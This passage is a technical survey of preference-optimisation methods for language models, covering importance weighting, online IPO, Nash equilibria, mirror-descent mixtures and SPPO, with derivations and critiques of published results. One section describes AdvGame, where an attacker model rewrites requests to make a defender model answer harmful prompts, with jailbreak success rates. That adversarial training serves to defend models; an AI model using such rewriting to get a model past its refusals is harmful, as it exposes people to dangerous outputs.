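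*SIPO* (Stabilized and Improved Preference Optimization; Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights for diffusion models, which generate images or videos by gradually removing noise. It builds on Diffusion-DPO, which applies the DPO loss to one randomly chosen denoising step, or timestep. At each timestep, SIPO calculates w, the probability of the step under the model divided by its probability under the process that added noise to the training image. It then takes 1/w for each image in the pair, limits both values to a narrow range around 1, and multiplies the gap by the larger one.

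The inverse is surprising, because importance sampling normally gives more weight to whatever the model is more likely to produce. It comes from an inconsistency in the derivation. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by w so that an average over the dataset stands in for an average over the model's own outputs, but they average the log-ratio in the KL penalty over the dataset without that weight. If both terms had the weight, as the argument requires, w would cancel out of the formula for the reward. SIPO is better understood as a way to limit the size of updates than as an off-policy correction.

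The experiments do show that limiting updates helps. They include a simpler version, DPO-C&M (clipping and masking), which limits w itself and multiplies the whole loss by the result. On the video model CogVideoX-2B, 1,000 steps of Diffusion-DPO reduced the score on the VBench video benchmark from 80.9 to 67.3. Training with DPO-C&M instead gave 81.5, and SIPO gave 81.7, so multiplying the loss by the limited weight was enough to prevent the collapse. Weights below 0.9 occurred only at timesteps 0 to 63 out of 1,000, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from reducing the influence of a few unreliable timesteps.

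In a test closer to the problem of responses from other models, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, on preferences between images from much stronger models. Diffusion-DPO made Stable Diffusion worse. Importance weights prevented the decline but did not clearly improve it.

### Different weights for different tokens

*PORT* (Preference Optimization via Robust Token-level reweighting) gives each token position its own weight. It addresses wrong labels rather than a mismatch between μ and the policy. Like WPO, it uses the policy's token probabilities, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from them.

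PORT first ranks all the tokens in a batch by their probability under the policy. It then compares the tokens at the same position in the two responses. If F_w and F_l are the fractions of tokens in the batch that are less likely than the preferred and dispreferred token, the weight for that position is

γ × exp(−ρ × (F_l − F_w)),

with γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3 in the main experiments. The weight multiplies the position's contribution to the log-ratio gap. If the dispreferred token ranks at the 80th percentile and the preferred one at the 30th, the weight is 1.29. If the ranks are reversed, it is 1.74. (A figure caption in the paper omits the minus sign, but the formula above matches the stated aim of reducing the influence of suspicious tokens.)

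When the policy assigns high probability to a dispreferred response, WPO gives the pair more weight because the response resembles the policy's own mistakes, while PORT gives it less weight because the label may be wrong. Which treatment is better depends on how reliable the labels are, and the policy's probabilities alone don't show that.

The case for PORT's ranks is partly theoretical. Zhu and colleagues show that, under an upper bound on the error from wrong labels, the best weights are smaller for tokens with large gradients and a high risk of a wrong label. They approximate these quantities with the difference in ranks, which takes little compute and has a correlation of 0.45 with them. Their condition for a guaranteed improvement also fails near the start of training if fewer than half the labels are wrong at random, because reducing a pair's weight then removes more correct information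 than noise.

In tests with 30 per cent of the AlpacaFarm labels flipped, PORT reached a win rate of 67.6 per cent with LLaMA2-7B, compared with 56.8 for DPO. With Qwen3-4B it reached 53.6, compared with 46.3 for DPO and 53.8 for SamS, a method that selects which examples to train on. These results are evidence that PORT helps with noisy labels, but not that it corrects for μ. With these settings, all its weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT increases the effective regularisation strength as well as changing the balance between tokens. A comparison with DPO at a larger τ would show how much of the gain comes from the weights rather than from stronger regularisation.

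PORT can be combined with a squared loss, but IPO's proof then does not apply. The weighted gap cannot be split into one number for each response, because each of PORT's weights depends on tokens from both.

### Token or sequence ratios, clipping or dropping

Reinforcement learning offers more options when the sampling probabilities are known. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) compares corrections for small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. The table shows five of these corrections. PPO and GSPO are widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, and TOPR is designed for off-policy data.

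| Method | Ratio | Accepted range | Treatment outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | Per token | Up to 2 | Cap the ratio |
| Masked importance sampling | Per token | 0.5 to 5 | Drop the token |
| PPO | Per token | 0.8 to 1.2 | Drop the token if the update would move the ratio further out |
| GSPO | Per response, geometric mean | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | Drop the response under the same condition |
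| TOPR | Per response | Up to 1 | Cap the ratio, for negatively rewarded responses only |

Token ratios have a much lower variance than the full product, but they leave a bias, as Hugging Face's *Paper Index* explains. Suppose μ begins 90 per cent of its responses formally and the policy only 10 per cent, but both continue the same way after a given opening. Every token ratio after the opening is 1, so 90 per cent of the training on later tokens still comes from formal responses. A sequence ratio multiplies each whole formal response by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which restores the policy's proportions.

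Token ratios are also harder to use in a preference loss. DPO and IPO apply a nonlinear function to the sum of all the token log-ratios, so the loss does not separate into one term per token. A developer could place the ratios inside the gap, as PORT does with its weights, or apply them to each token's gradient. Either way, the derivation of IPO's opponent no longer holds.

GSPO's geometric mean resembles WPO's weight but keeps the denominator. A preference loss could use the same idea when μ is known, with the weight

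[π(y)/μ(y)]^(1/n).

This weight is exactly 1 when the policy equals μ, without any alignment. The correction is still slight, because the exponent of 1/n brings most weights close to 1.

The accepted ranges do not transfer to preference datasets. In the earlier example, where token log-ratios had a standard deviation of 0.1 and responses had 300 tokens, about 97 per cent of responses would fall outside GSPO's range. Dropping out-of-range responses is especially risky with preference datasets, because the correction is supposed to emphasise the responses that the policy favours most strongly relative to μ. Capping their weights at least keeps them in the loss.

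Marek and Ryabinin also explain why limiting the ratios can destabilise reinforcement learning. If every response receives the same reward, training should leave the model unchanged on average, as it does with exact ratios. Limiting the ratios introduces a small pull towards the model that generated the responses. When that model is a slightly altered copy of the one in training and is updated along with it, the errors accumulate. Score centering calculates and subtracts this pull. With the most heavily compressed sampler in their tests of a 30-billion-parameter model, training accuracy was 30 per cent with score centering, 12 per cent with truncated importance sampling and below 5 per cent with every other method.

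A pairwise loss with symmetric weights largely avoids this problem. If y and y′ are equally likely to win and the gap is zero, the update when y wins is the exact opposite of the update when y′ wins. The two updates cancel under any symmetric weight, but not under one-sided weights.

### Putting the weights into code

WPO and PORT both treat their weights as constants when calculating gradients. An implementation calculates the weights from the current policy, then detaches them from the computation graph. The weights still need to be recalculated at every step because the policy changes.

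The scale of the weights also affects the size of the gradient. If the average pair weight is 0.5, the average gradient is roughly half as large, which in simple gradient descent resembles a lower learning rate. The Adam optimiser mostly cancels such a constant factor. Dividing each pair weight by the batch average removes the factor for any optimiser, but some prompts can still count more than others. If the responses to one prompt each have a weight of 0.6 and those to another each have a weight of 0.3, the first prompt's pair still counts four times as much.

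For losses that use single responses labelled good or bad, Zhou and colleagues weight each response separately, then rescale the weights so that those of the good responses in a batch sum to 1, as do those of the bad responses. Such rescaling would be a mistake in IPO if preferred and dispreferred responses in a batch got different factors, because the weight would then depend on the label. As with exact weights, any cap should apply to each response separately. This matters for sampled alignment because its weights can exceed 1.

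PORT's weights depend on the batch in another way, because PORT computes its ranks from the batch's tokens. With the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Zhu and colleagues measured win rates of 39.1 per cent with one pair per batch, 42.8 per cent with four and 44.3 per cent with 16.

Useful quantities to log include the average and spread of w(y_w) and w(y_l) separately, their correlation with response length, and the share of the total weight held by the largest few pairs. With separate logs, one could see, for instance, that the preferred responses come from a stronger model and have consistently lower weights. A low effective sample size is a useful warning, but a high one does not show that the correction works, since equal weights have an effective sample size of 100 per cent and correct nothing.

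Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, supports several of these losses. According to its *DPO Trainer* documentation, the option "ipo" selects the IPO loss, and "sppo_hard" selects a version of SPPO that replaces estimated win probabilities with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A separate switch, "use_weighting", turns on WPO, which multiplies the selected loss by the weights and is incompatible with the AOT family of losses. The standard metrics include the log-probabilities of both responses and the gap between their scaled log-ratios, but users have to add statistics on the weights themselves. The EasyDeL library has options with the same three names.

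Exact importance weights require custom code in TRL's DPO trainer, whose standard dataset format contains a prompt and two responses but no sampling probabilities. TRL's trainer for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, does offer truncated and masked importance sampling, per token or per sequence.

The derivation of IPO uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens, but the "ipo" option in TRL releases from early 2025 divided this sum by the number of tokens. This difference has a large effect, and it is unclear from the current description of "ipo" which version the option uses, so users may need to check the code of their installed release.

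Averaging log-ratios over tokens changes the meaning of τ. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. For two 300-token responses, a gap of 5 between averages corresponds to a gap of 1,500 between sums, so matching the original target would require τ = 30. Averaging also changes the optimal policy when lengths differ. Each response's average log-ratio, rather than its total, equals a constant plus its win rate divided by τ. The total is the average multiplied by the response's length in tokens, so the regularisation is weaker for long responses than for short ones, and the policy no longer maximises the win rate minus τ times the KL divergence.

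## What does IPO become when the policy supplies its own responses?

Online IPO generates new responses instead of using importance weights to make old ones representative of the current policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) defines it as IPO with both responses in each pair sampled from the current policy, π, rather than from a fixed distribution, μ. The loss on a pair is still (gap − 1/(2τ))².

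For each prompt, the policy writes two responses, and a preference model trained on human comparisons estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss counts the pair in both orders, with weight p for the order in which the first response wins and 1 − p for the other. This avoids the noise of a single random label. Gradients do not pass through the sampling step, so each update treats the two responses as fixed.

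### A policy that is its own opponent

Offline, the policy that minimises the IPO loss is π_ref(y) × exp(p(y≻μ)/τ) / Z. Online, the opponent is the policy itself, which changes with every update. Training can come to rest only at a policy that is already the IPO optimum against itself:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(p(y≻π)/τ) / Z.

Because π appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point condition rather than a formula that gives π directly.

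Changing the opponent can affect which response the policy favours. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.1. Suppose also that raters prefer A to each of B and C 55 per cent of the time, and B to C 95 per cent of the time.

| Opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mix of the three (offline IPO) | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| The policy itself (online IPO) | 53.8% | 41.1% | 5.1% |

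A beats both alternatives, but offline IPO favours B because a third of the opponent's responses are C, which B beats by a wide margin. The online policy rarely produces C, so B gains little from beating it. At τ = 0.01, offline IPO gives B more than 99.9 per cent of the probability, while the online fixed point gives A about 99 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that for each such case some sampling distribution makes IPO favour the response that beats all others, but no single distribution does so for every case.

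### The regularised preference game

The online fixed point is also the solution of a game. Two players choose policies π₁ and π₂, and the first receives

p(π₁≻π₂) − τ × KL(π₁‖π_ref) + τ × KL(π₂‖π_ref),

where p(π₁≻π₂) is the probability that a response from π₁ beats one from π₂. The second player receives 1 minus this amount. A player cannot affect the opponent's KL term, so the best reply to π₂ maximises the win rate against π₂ minus τ times the player's own KL divergence. This is the IPO objective with μ = π₂. A policy that satisfies the fixed-point condition is therefore the best reply to itself. If both players use it, neither gains by changing policy alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

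Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced this game for language models and proved that it has exactly one equilibrium. A short calculation shows why two different policies cannot both satisfy the fixed-point condition. If π and π′ both do, let d(y) = π(y) − π′(y). Taking logarithms of the two conditions, subtracting one from the other, multiplying by d(y) and summing over responses gives

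KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π) = (1/τ) × Σ d(y) × d(y′) × p(y≻y′), summed over all y and y′.

The sum contains each pair in both orders, and p(y≻y′) + p(y′≻y) = 1, so it equals half the square of Σ d(y). This is zero because each policy's probabilities sum to one. Both KL divergences are therefore zero, so the policies are the same.

A rival policy can win more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy only if it is further from the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, a rival that wins 60 per cent of the time must have a KL divergence from the reference at least 1 higher than the equilibrium policy's.

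Munos and colleagues also argue that an equilibrium suits a population with divided preferences. In their example, three groups of raters each have one strong preference among three responses and are otherwise indifferent, and the combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of raters, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the response with the slightly higher score. The equilibrium without a penalty assigns the responses probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 per cent, which change smoothly with the sizes of the groups. But a randomising policy does not match each response to the people who prefer it.

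### The same average gradient as self-play

In self-play, the policy increases its payoff in this game by gradient ascent against a frozen copy of itself. Write v(y) for a response's win rate against the policy and u(y) for its log-ratio. The self-play gradient is the average, over the policy's responses, of

∇log π(y) × (v(y) − τ × u(y)).

Online IPO follows the same direction on average. The earlier proof for IPO shows that labels can replace differences in win rates, so the loss has the same gradient as the average of (e(y) − e(y′))², where e(y) = u(y) − v(y)/τ. With the samples and win rates held fixed, this gradient is

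2 × the average of (e(y) − e(y′)) × (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)).

Expanding the product gives four terms. Two of them combine e for one response with the gradient for the other. These average to zero because the responses are independent and ∇log π(y) averages zero over the policy's own responses. The other two terms are equal and add up to 4 times the average of e(y) × ∇log π(y), which is −4/τ times the self-play gradient. Minimising the loss reverses the sign, so both methods move the policy in the same direction. (Calandriello and colleagues give the factor as 2/τ because their proof counts each pair in only one order.)

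Individual updates still differ, because online IPO changes the log-probabilities of both responses in opposite directions, while ordinary self-play updates only one. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which using both responses reduces the variance of the gradient. But when there are only two possible responses and the policy makes them equally likely, the two estimates they compare are identical, so the variance is not reduced.

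### Why online DPO is different

DPO does not have this connection to the game. At a stationary point of online DPO, the preference probabilities implied by the policy must match the true ones on average, as in the offline condition, but the average is now over responses sampled from the current policy. At the equilibrium of the game, τ times the gap between two responses equals the difference between their win rates. For the equilibrium to satisfy DPO's condition too, σ would have to turn that difference into the right probability.

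With two responses, this works only if raters have no preference. Suppose raters prefer y₁ 90 per cent of the time. The difference between the two responses' win rates against any policy is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so online IPO settles at a scaled gap of 0.4. DPO settles where σ(τ × gap) = 0.9, which is a scaled gap of 2.2. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, online IPO gives y₁ a probability of 60 per cent and online DPO gives it 90 per cent.

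The two can coincide in special cases, such as a symmetric cycle with a uniform reference policy. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO and the solution of offline DPO.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Training may not reach a fixed point even when one exists. In the earlier cyclic example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 90 per cent of the time. With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium is uniform. But if a developer works in rounds, each time sampling a large dataset from the current policy and fully minimising the IPO loss on it, a small initial imbalance grows when τ = 0.1.

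| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| 4 | 96% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 98% | 2% |

After round 4, each new policy puts most of its probability on the response that beats the previous policy's most likely response. The procedure shrinks small deviations from the uniform policy only if τ is greater than about 0.23.

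Smaller steps also help. Mirror descent, a standard method for such games, updates the policy by

log π_next(y) = (1 − ητ) × log π(y) + ητ × log π_ref(y) + η × p(y≻π) + a constant,

where η is the step size. Minimising the loss completely in each round corresponds to η = 1/τ, which is 10 here. Near the equilibrium, the policy settles if η is below about 3.2.

Chen and colleagues prove that iterative IPO can oscillate indefinitely for some settings and identify others that guarantee stability. They also consider replacing the reference policy with the latest policy. With complete replacement in the cyclic example, no constant step size makes the policy settle at the equilibrium. When preferences have a clear order, complete replacement can instead make the policy collapse onto one response. If response a beats b and c, and b beats c, each 90 per cent of the time, the policy gives response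 a 99.9 per cent of the probability after two full rounds at τ = 0.1. With a fixed reference policy, response a has 96.5 per cent at the equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues do not expect plain self-play to converge in general, because policies can circle the equilibrium even when their average approaches it. Using that average would mean storing many past models. With mirror descent on the regularised game, the latest policy provably converges, but the guaranteed speed depends on the smallest non-zero probability under the reference policy, which is minute for whole responses from a language model.

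### Playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, replaces the opponent with a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ).

The next policy is proportional to m(y) × exp(η × p(y≻m)). With a step size that shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T rounds is at most

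8 / (τ² × (T + 1)).

This bound applies to the latest policy and does not depend on the smallest reference probability. However, it is loose. At τ = 0.1, it falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds. It also assumes that each response has its own separate probability, which is updated exactly.

The practical version, Nash-MD-PG, takes policy-gradient steps. One response comes from the current policy and its opponent comes from a mixture

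m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) × π_ref(y)^β.

Calandriello and colleagues introduce IPO-MD, which draws both responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, then applies the IPO loss. Developers set the mixing parameter β separately from τ. Setting β = 0 gives self-play, and β = 1 trains against the reference policy.

Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD share the fixed point

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(p(y≻m)/τ) / Z.

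The average gradients of Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD contain the same expression, but Nash-MD-PG averages it over the policy's responses and IPO-MD over the mixture's. The two methods can therefore take different paths to the same point.

The fixed-point policy is the best reply to the mixture, not to itself. Raising the formula to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((1 − β) × p(y≻m)/τ).

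The mixture is therefore the equilibrium of the game with regularisation strength τ/(1−β). When β = 0.125, this strength is 14 per cent higher than τ. The trained policy is further from the reference than the mixture is, because its log-ratio gaps are 1/(1−β) times as large. A developer who wanted the equilibrium policy would have to deploy the mixture instead of the trained policy.

Mixing keeps weaker responses in the comparisons. The next table shows the result of applying IPO-MD to the ordered example with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1.

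| β | Opponent: a, b, c | Trained policy: a, b, c | Gap a–b | Gap b–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5%, 1.9%, 1.6% | 96.5%, 1.9%, 1.6% | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 79%, 13%, 8% | 96.5%, 2.5%, 1.1% | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 93%, 6%, 0.4% | 2.7 | 2.7 |

When the policy is trained against its own responses, it barely distinguishes b from c, although raters prefer b to c 90 per cent of the time. This is because b and c are nearly always compared with a, which beats both equally often. This matters little while the policy produces a, but the ranking of b and c could matter on related prompts where the policy has not learned to produce a good response.

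### Mixing one token at a time

Sampling from the exact mixture is impractical because its normalising constant is a sum over all possible responses. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token distributions. At each position, they weight the policy's logits by 1 − β and the reference policy's logits by β, add them, apply a softmax and draw one token.

Token-level mixing gives a different distribution from the exact mixture. Suppose the policy and the reference policy both begin half their responses with "Yes" and half with "No". After "Yes", they give the same probabilities to what follows. After "No", the policy gives two possible continuations probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, while the reference policy gives them 10 and 90. With β = 0.5, token-level mixing still starts half the responses with "Yes", but the exact mixture starts 62.5 per cent of them that way, because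 it gives less weight to openings after which the two policies differ.

The IPO derivation still holds under token-level mixing, because both responses are independent draws from one distribution, which becomes the opponent. But that distribution is no longer exactly the equilibrium for τ/(1−β), and Munos and colleagues leave the size of the difference to future work.

### The summarisation experiment

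Calandriello and colleagues compared these methods on summarisation. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned to write summaries. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on 92,820 human comparisons, labelled the new pairs. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged the final summaries. The reinforcement learning (RL) baseline used a reward model of the same size as the preference model.

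To choose settings, they saved each model every 2,000 steps up to 30,000 and tried five values of τ between 0.1 and 10. For IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG, they also tried β = 0.125 and β = 0.25. They selected the checkpoint that did best against a fixed RL model on 2,000 validation prompts, then trained each method again with three random seeds. For each pair of methods, they compared every seed of one with every seed of the other, giving nine comparisons, each on 2,000 prompts from another validation set. The table gives average win rates, with standard deviations across the nine comparisons in brackets.

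| Opponent | Online IPO | IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 79.1% (1.2) | 77.8% (0.4) |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% (3.0) | 60.8% (2.6) |
| Online DPO | 60.8% (3.8) | 60.0% (2.8) |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% (2.5) | 59.4% (2.0) |
| IPO-MD | 51.5% (2.4) | – |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the other methods. These wins do not establish Calandriello and colleagues' suggestion that the two were closer to the equilibrium, because a policy outside the comparison might still beat them. A direct test would be to train a new policy to beat each of them, with the same penalty for moving away from the reference.

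The selected settings further weaken the connection with the theory. Online IPO did best at τ = 1. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, no response at the fixed point for this τ can be more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy. The policy's win rate against any opponent is therefore at most 2.7 times the reference policy's. In a very similar experiment by Munos and colleagues, the RLHF model beat the starting model 99 per cent of the time. If the same was true here, a policy at the fixed point could beat the RL model only about 3 per cent of the time, not the reported 79 per cent. Either the code scales log-ratios differently, for example by averaging them over tokens, or training took the network far from the fixed point.

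Tuning may also explain part of the difference between methods. SLiC did best at τ = 10, the largest value in the search, so a larger value might have improved its results. The τ reported for Nash-MD-PG is 0.008, which is outside the stated range and equals the value that Munos and colleagues used. IPO-MD's τ is 125 times as large, so the two methods did not have the same fixed point in this experiment.

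Calandriello and colleagues acknowledge that one task and a 770-million-parameter model are a limited test, and propose trying a conversational model with more than 100 billion parameters. They found that online methods did much better than offline ones, but caution that the set-up strongly favoured online methods. The starting model already wrote good summaries, so its own responses were useful from the first step.

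The evidence for mixing is inconsistent. In the experiment by Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125 beat self-play 59.2 per cent of the time according to PaLM 2, but only 50.4 per cent of the time with β = 0.25. The model trained against the fixed starting model did much worse, losing to self-play 78.9 per cent of the time. It even beat the starting model less often than self-play did, 94.3 per cent of the time compared with 98.3. A true best reply to the starting model should score higher than self-play on the regularised objective, but this model scored lower on that too. The fixed opponent probably became too easy to provide a useful training signal, so a changing opponent can improve optimisation as well as change the target.

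### Later uses

Wei and colleagues extend IPO to problems with separate preferences for reward and cost. Their method maximises the probability that a response wins on reward while limiting the probability that it has a higher cost than the response it is compared with. Its online variant is the IPO-based method described earlier.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) applies IPO-MD to two models that train together, an attacker and a defender. In its method, AdvGame, which first appeared in December 2025, the defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. The attacker rewrites both kinds of request to make the defender do the opposite. A judge model compares two responses from the defender and two rewritten prompts from the attacker, so the defender and attacker each have their own preference loss.

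AdvGame-IPO-MD samples from a moving average of the trained model's parameters rather than from the geometric mixture, because common inference software does not support mixing two models' logits. If training converges, the moving average matches the current model. Unlike the geometric mixture, it therefore changes only the path to online IPO's fixed point, not the fixed point itself.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. ArenaHard measures general usefulness, and the other columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded. AdvGame-DPO-MD uses the DPO loss with the same moving-average sampling, and AdvGame-GRPO uses reinforcement learning with numerical scores from the judge.

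| Method | ArenaHard | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5 | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame-IPO-MD | 64.4 | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 61.3 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO without the moving average | 60.6 | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 51.5 | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

IPO-MD and DPO-MD performed similarly, so IPO's link to the equilibrium gave no clear advantage. With Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often after training with IPO-MD (9.6 per cent) than with DPO-MD (7.4 per cent). But the IPO-MD model answered more of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, 78.8 per cent compared with 69.9. Both models answered fewer than the original, which answered 98.8 per cent. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts can sound dangerous, both methods raised the share of prompts answered, from 84.4 per cent to 89.6 with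 IPO-MD and 88.0 with DPO-MD.

Paulus and colleagues' printed formula for IPO-MD multiplies the log-ratio gap by τ but keeps the target at 1/(2τ). With their setting of τ = 0.1, this makes the target gap 50 instead of 5. If the code follows the printed formula, the regularisation is ten times weaker than in standard IPO, which complicates the comparison of losses.

The source of the responses had a larger effect than the choice between IPO and DPO. In the DPO version, sampling from the current model instead of the moving average raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent. The effect could be larger or smaller with the IPO loss. Paulus and colleagues suggest that fully on-policy training may overfit to recent changes. How the judge rated responses also mattered. When DPO-MD used separate numerical scores instead of direct comparisons, HarmBench attacks succeeded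 14.1 per cent of the time, close to GRPO's 14.9, so GRPO's weaker results may come largely from its scores.

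## How does SPPO work, and can it use responses the policy did not write?

Online IPO keeps one reference policy throughout training. Self-Play Preference Optimisation (SPPO) trains in rounds, and each round uses the latest policy as the new reference. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from the update

π_next(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η × p(y≻π_t)) / Z,

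where π_t is the policy at the start of round t and η is the step size. This is the optimal IPO policy when π_t serves as both the reference policy and the sampling distribution, and τ = 1/η. Suppose π_t gives A and B equal probabilities, and raters prefer A 90 per cent of the time. The win rates against π_t are 0.7 and 0.3, so A's probability rises to 60 per cent with η = 1 and to 98 per cent with η = 10.

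Nothing in the update pulls the policy back towards the original model, so the goal is the equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoff is its win rate. No other policy, however far from the original model, beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

### From the update to a loss

Taking logarithms of the update gives

log(π_next(y)/π_t(y)) = η × p(y≻π_t) − log Z.

IPO would subtract the equation for a second response to cancel log Z, and so would REBEL and Direct Nash Optimization, two methods from the same period. SPPO keeps the equation for a single response and replaces log Z with η/2. The loss is

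the average over y from π_t of [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η × (p(y≻π_t) − 1/2)]².

A response that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. Responses with higher win rates should become more likely, and those with lower win rates less likely.

In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
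2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates the win probability for every pair of responses.
3. The average of a response's five win probabilities, counting a tie with itself, becomes its estimated win rate.
4. Training minimises the loss on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, which produces the next policy.

The general algorithm can keep all five responses. Wu and colleagues kept two to make the comparison with iterative DPO fair.

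A preference model is convenient but not essential. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that a single preference label can replace the win rate if both responses are independent draws from π_t. This works because least squares fits the average label, which for a fixed response y is its win rate against π_t.

### The same loss beside IPO

With one pair and a certain label, let a be the log-ratio of the preferred response divided by η, and b that of the other response. Both log-ratios are relative to π_t. Wu and colleagues compare the two losses in this form:

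SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

IPO: (a − b − 1)².

A little algebra shows how they are related:

(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)².

SPPO's loss is half of IPO's plus a penalty on the sum of the two log-ratios, a for the preferred response and b for the other. If a = −1 and b = −2, both responses have become less likely. IPO's loss is still zero because the gap a − b is on target, while SPPO's is 4.5. Wu and colleagues consider this difference important when there is only one pair per prompt, because a pairwise loss can widen the gap without making the preferred response more likely.

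The penalty also reduces the size of the step, so the same η gives a larger step in IPO than in SPPO. IPO's target gap here is η, which corresponds to τ = 1/(2η) in the standard loss. With independent draws from π_t, IPO fits a gap of 2η times the difference in win rates, whereas SPPO's targets differ by only η times that difference.

### What the guarantee covers

Wu and colleagues prove that SPPO approaches the equilibrium at a rate of O(1/√T) over T rounds. The proof assumes that each round carries out the multiplicative update exactly, and it concerns the average of the policies from all the rounds. Their argument, which builds on a 1999 theorem by Freund and Schapire, implies that a rival's win rate against this average policy is at most

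1/2 + η/4 + KL(rival‖starting policy)/(ηT).

Raising η increases the second term and reduces the third. The η that minimises their sum is proportional to 1/√T, and the sum is then √(KL/T). Suppose a rival always gives one response, which the starting policy produces with probability e^−100, so the KL divergence is 100. Guaranteeing that this rival wins at most 55 per cent of the time takes 40,000 rounds with η = 0.1. The experiments used three rounds with η = 1,000, which puts the bound far above 1, so it guarantees nothing about the rival's win rate.

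The cyclic example, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, shows why the average matters. The table applies the exact update with η = 5.

| Policy | a | b | c | Highest win rate of any response against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% | 54% |
| After round 2 | 30% | 22% | 48% | 57% |
| After round 4 | 9% | 54% | 37% | 61% |
| After round 6 | 33% | 65% | 3% | 75% |
| After round 8 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 86% |
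| Average of the start and all eight rounds | 39% | 37% | 25% | 55% |

The policy spirals away from the uniform equilibrium, and after eight rounds response c beats it 86 per cent of the time, but no response beats the average policy more than 55 per cent of the time.

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) ran SPPO itself on a similar cycle of three responses. It circled the equilibrium much as the exact update did, so replacing log Z with a constant did not prevent the cycling.

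*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that storing and running every past model to use this average would take too much storage and compute, so developers use the last policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

Other updates do make the last policy converge. Liu and colleagues keep the reference policy fixed until training reaches the equilibrium of the regularised game, and only then replace the reference. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves convergence for an "optimistic" multiplicative update, which uses the change in win rates since the previous round to anticipate the next round. Both proofs require an equilibrium that gives every available response some probability. The cyclic example meets this condition, but it is a strong assumption for language, where most possible responses are nonsense.

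### Replacing log Z with a constant

The constant η/2 is almost always smaller than log Z, where Z is the average of exp(η × p(y≻π_t)) over the policy's responses. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. A policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2, so log Z is at least η/2, with equality only if every response has a win rate of 1/2.

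The target probabilities, π_t(y) × exp(η × (p(y≻π_t) − 1/2)), therefore add up to more than one. If raters always agree on a strict ranking of many equally likely responses, the total is 1.04 for η = 1, 14.8 for η = 10 and about 10^214 for η = 1,000.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant with the opposite extreme, in which a coin flip decides each pair of responses. They show that log Z then approaches η/2 as the number of responses, K, grows. But when K is large, the two differ by roughly η²/(8K), so with η = 1,000 the difference falls to 1 only at about 125,000 responses per prompt. Wu and colleagues also calculate that log Z is close to η for a strict ranking, and they suggest tuning the constant as an option.

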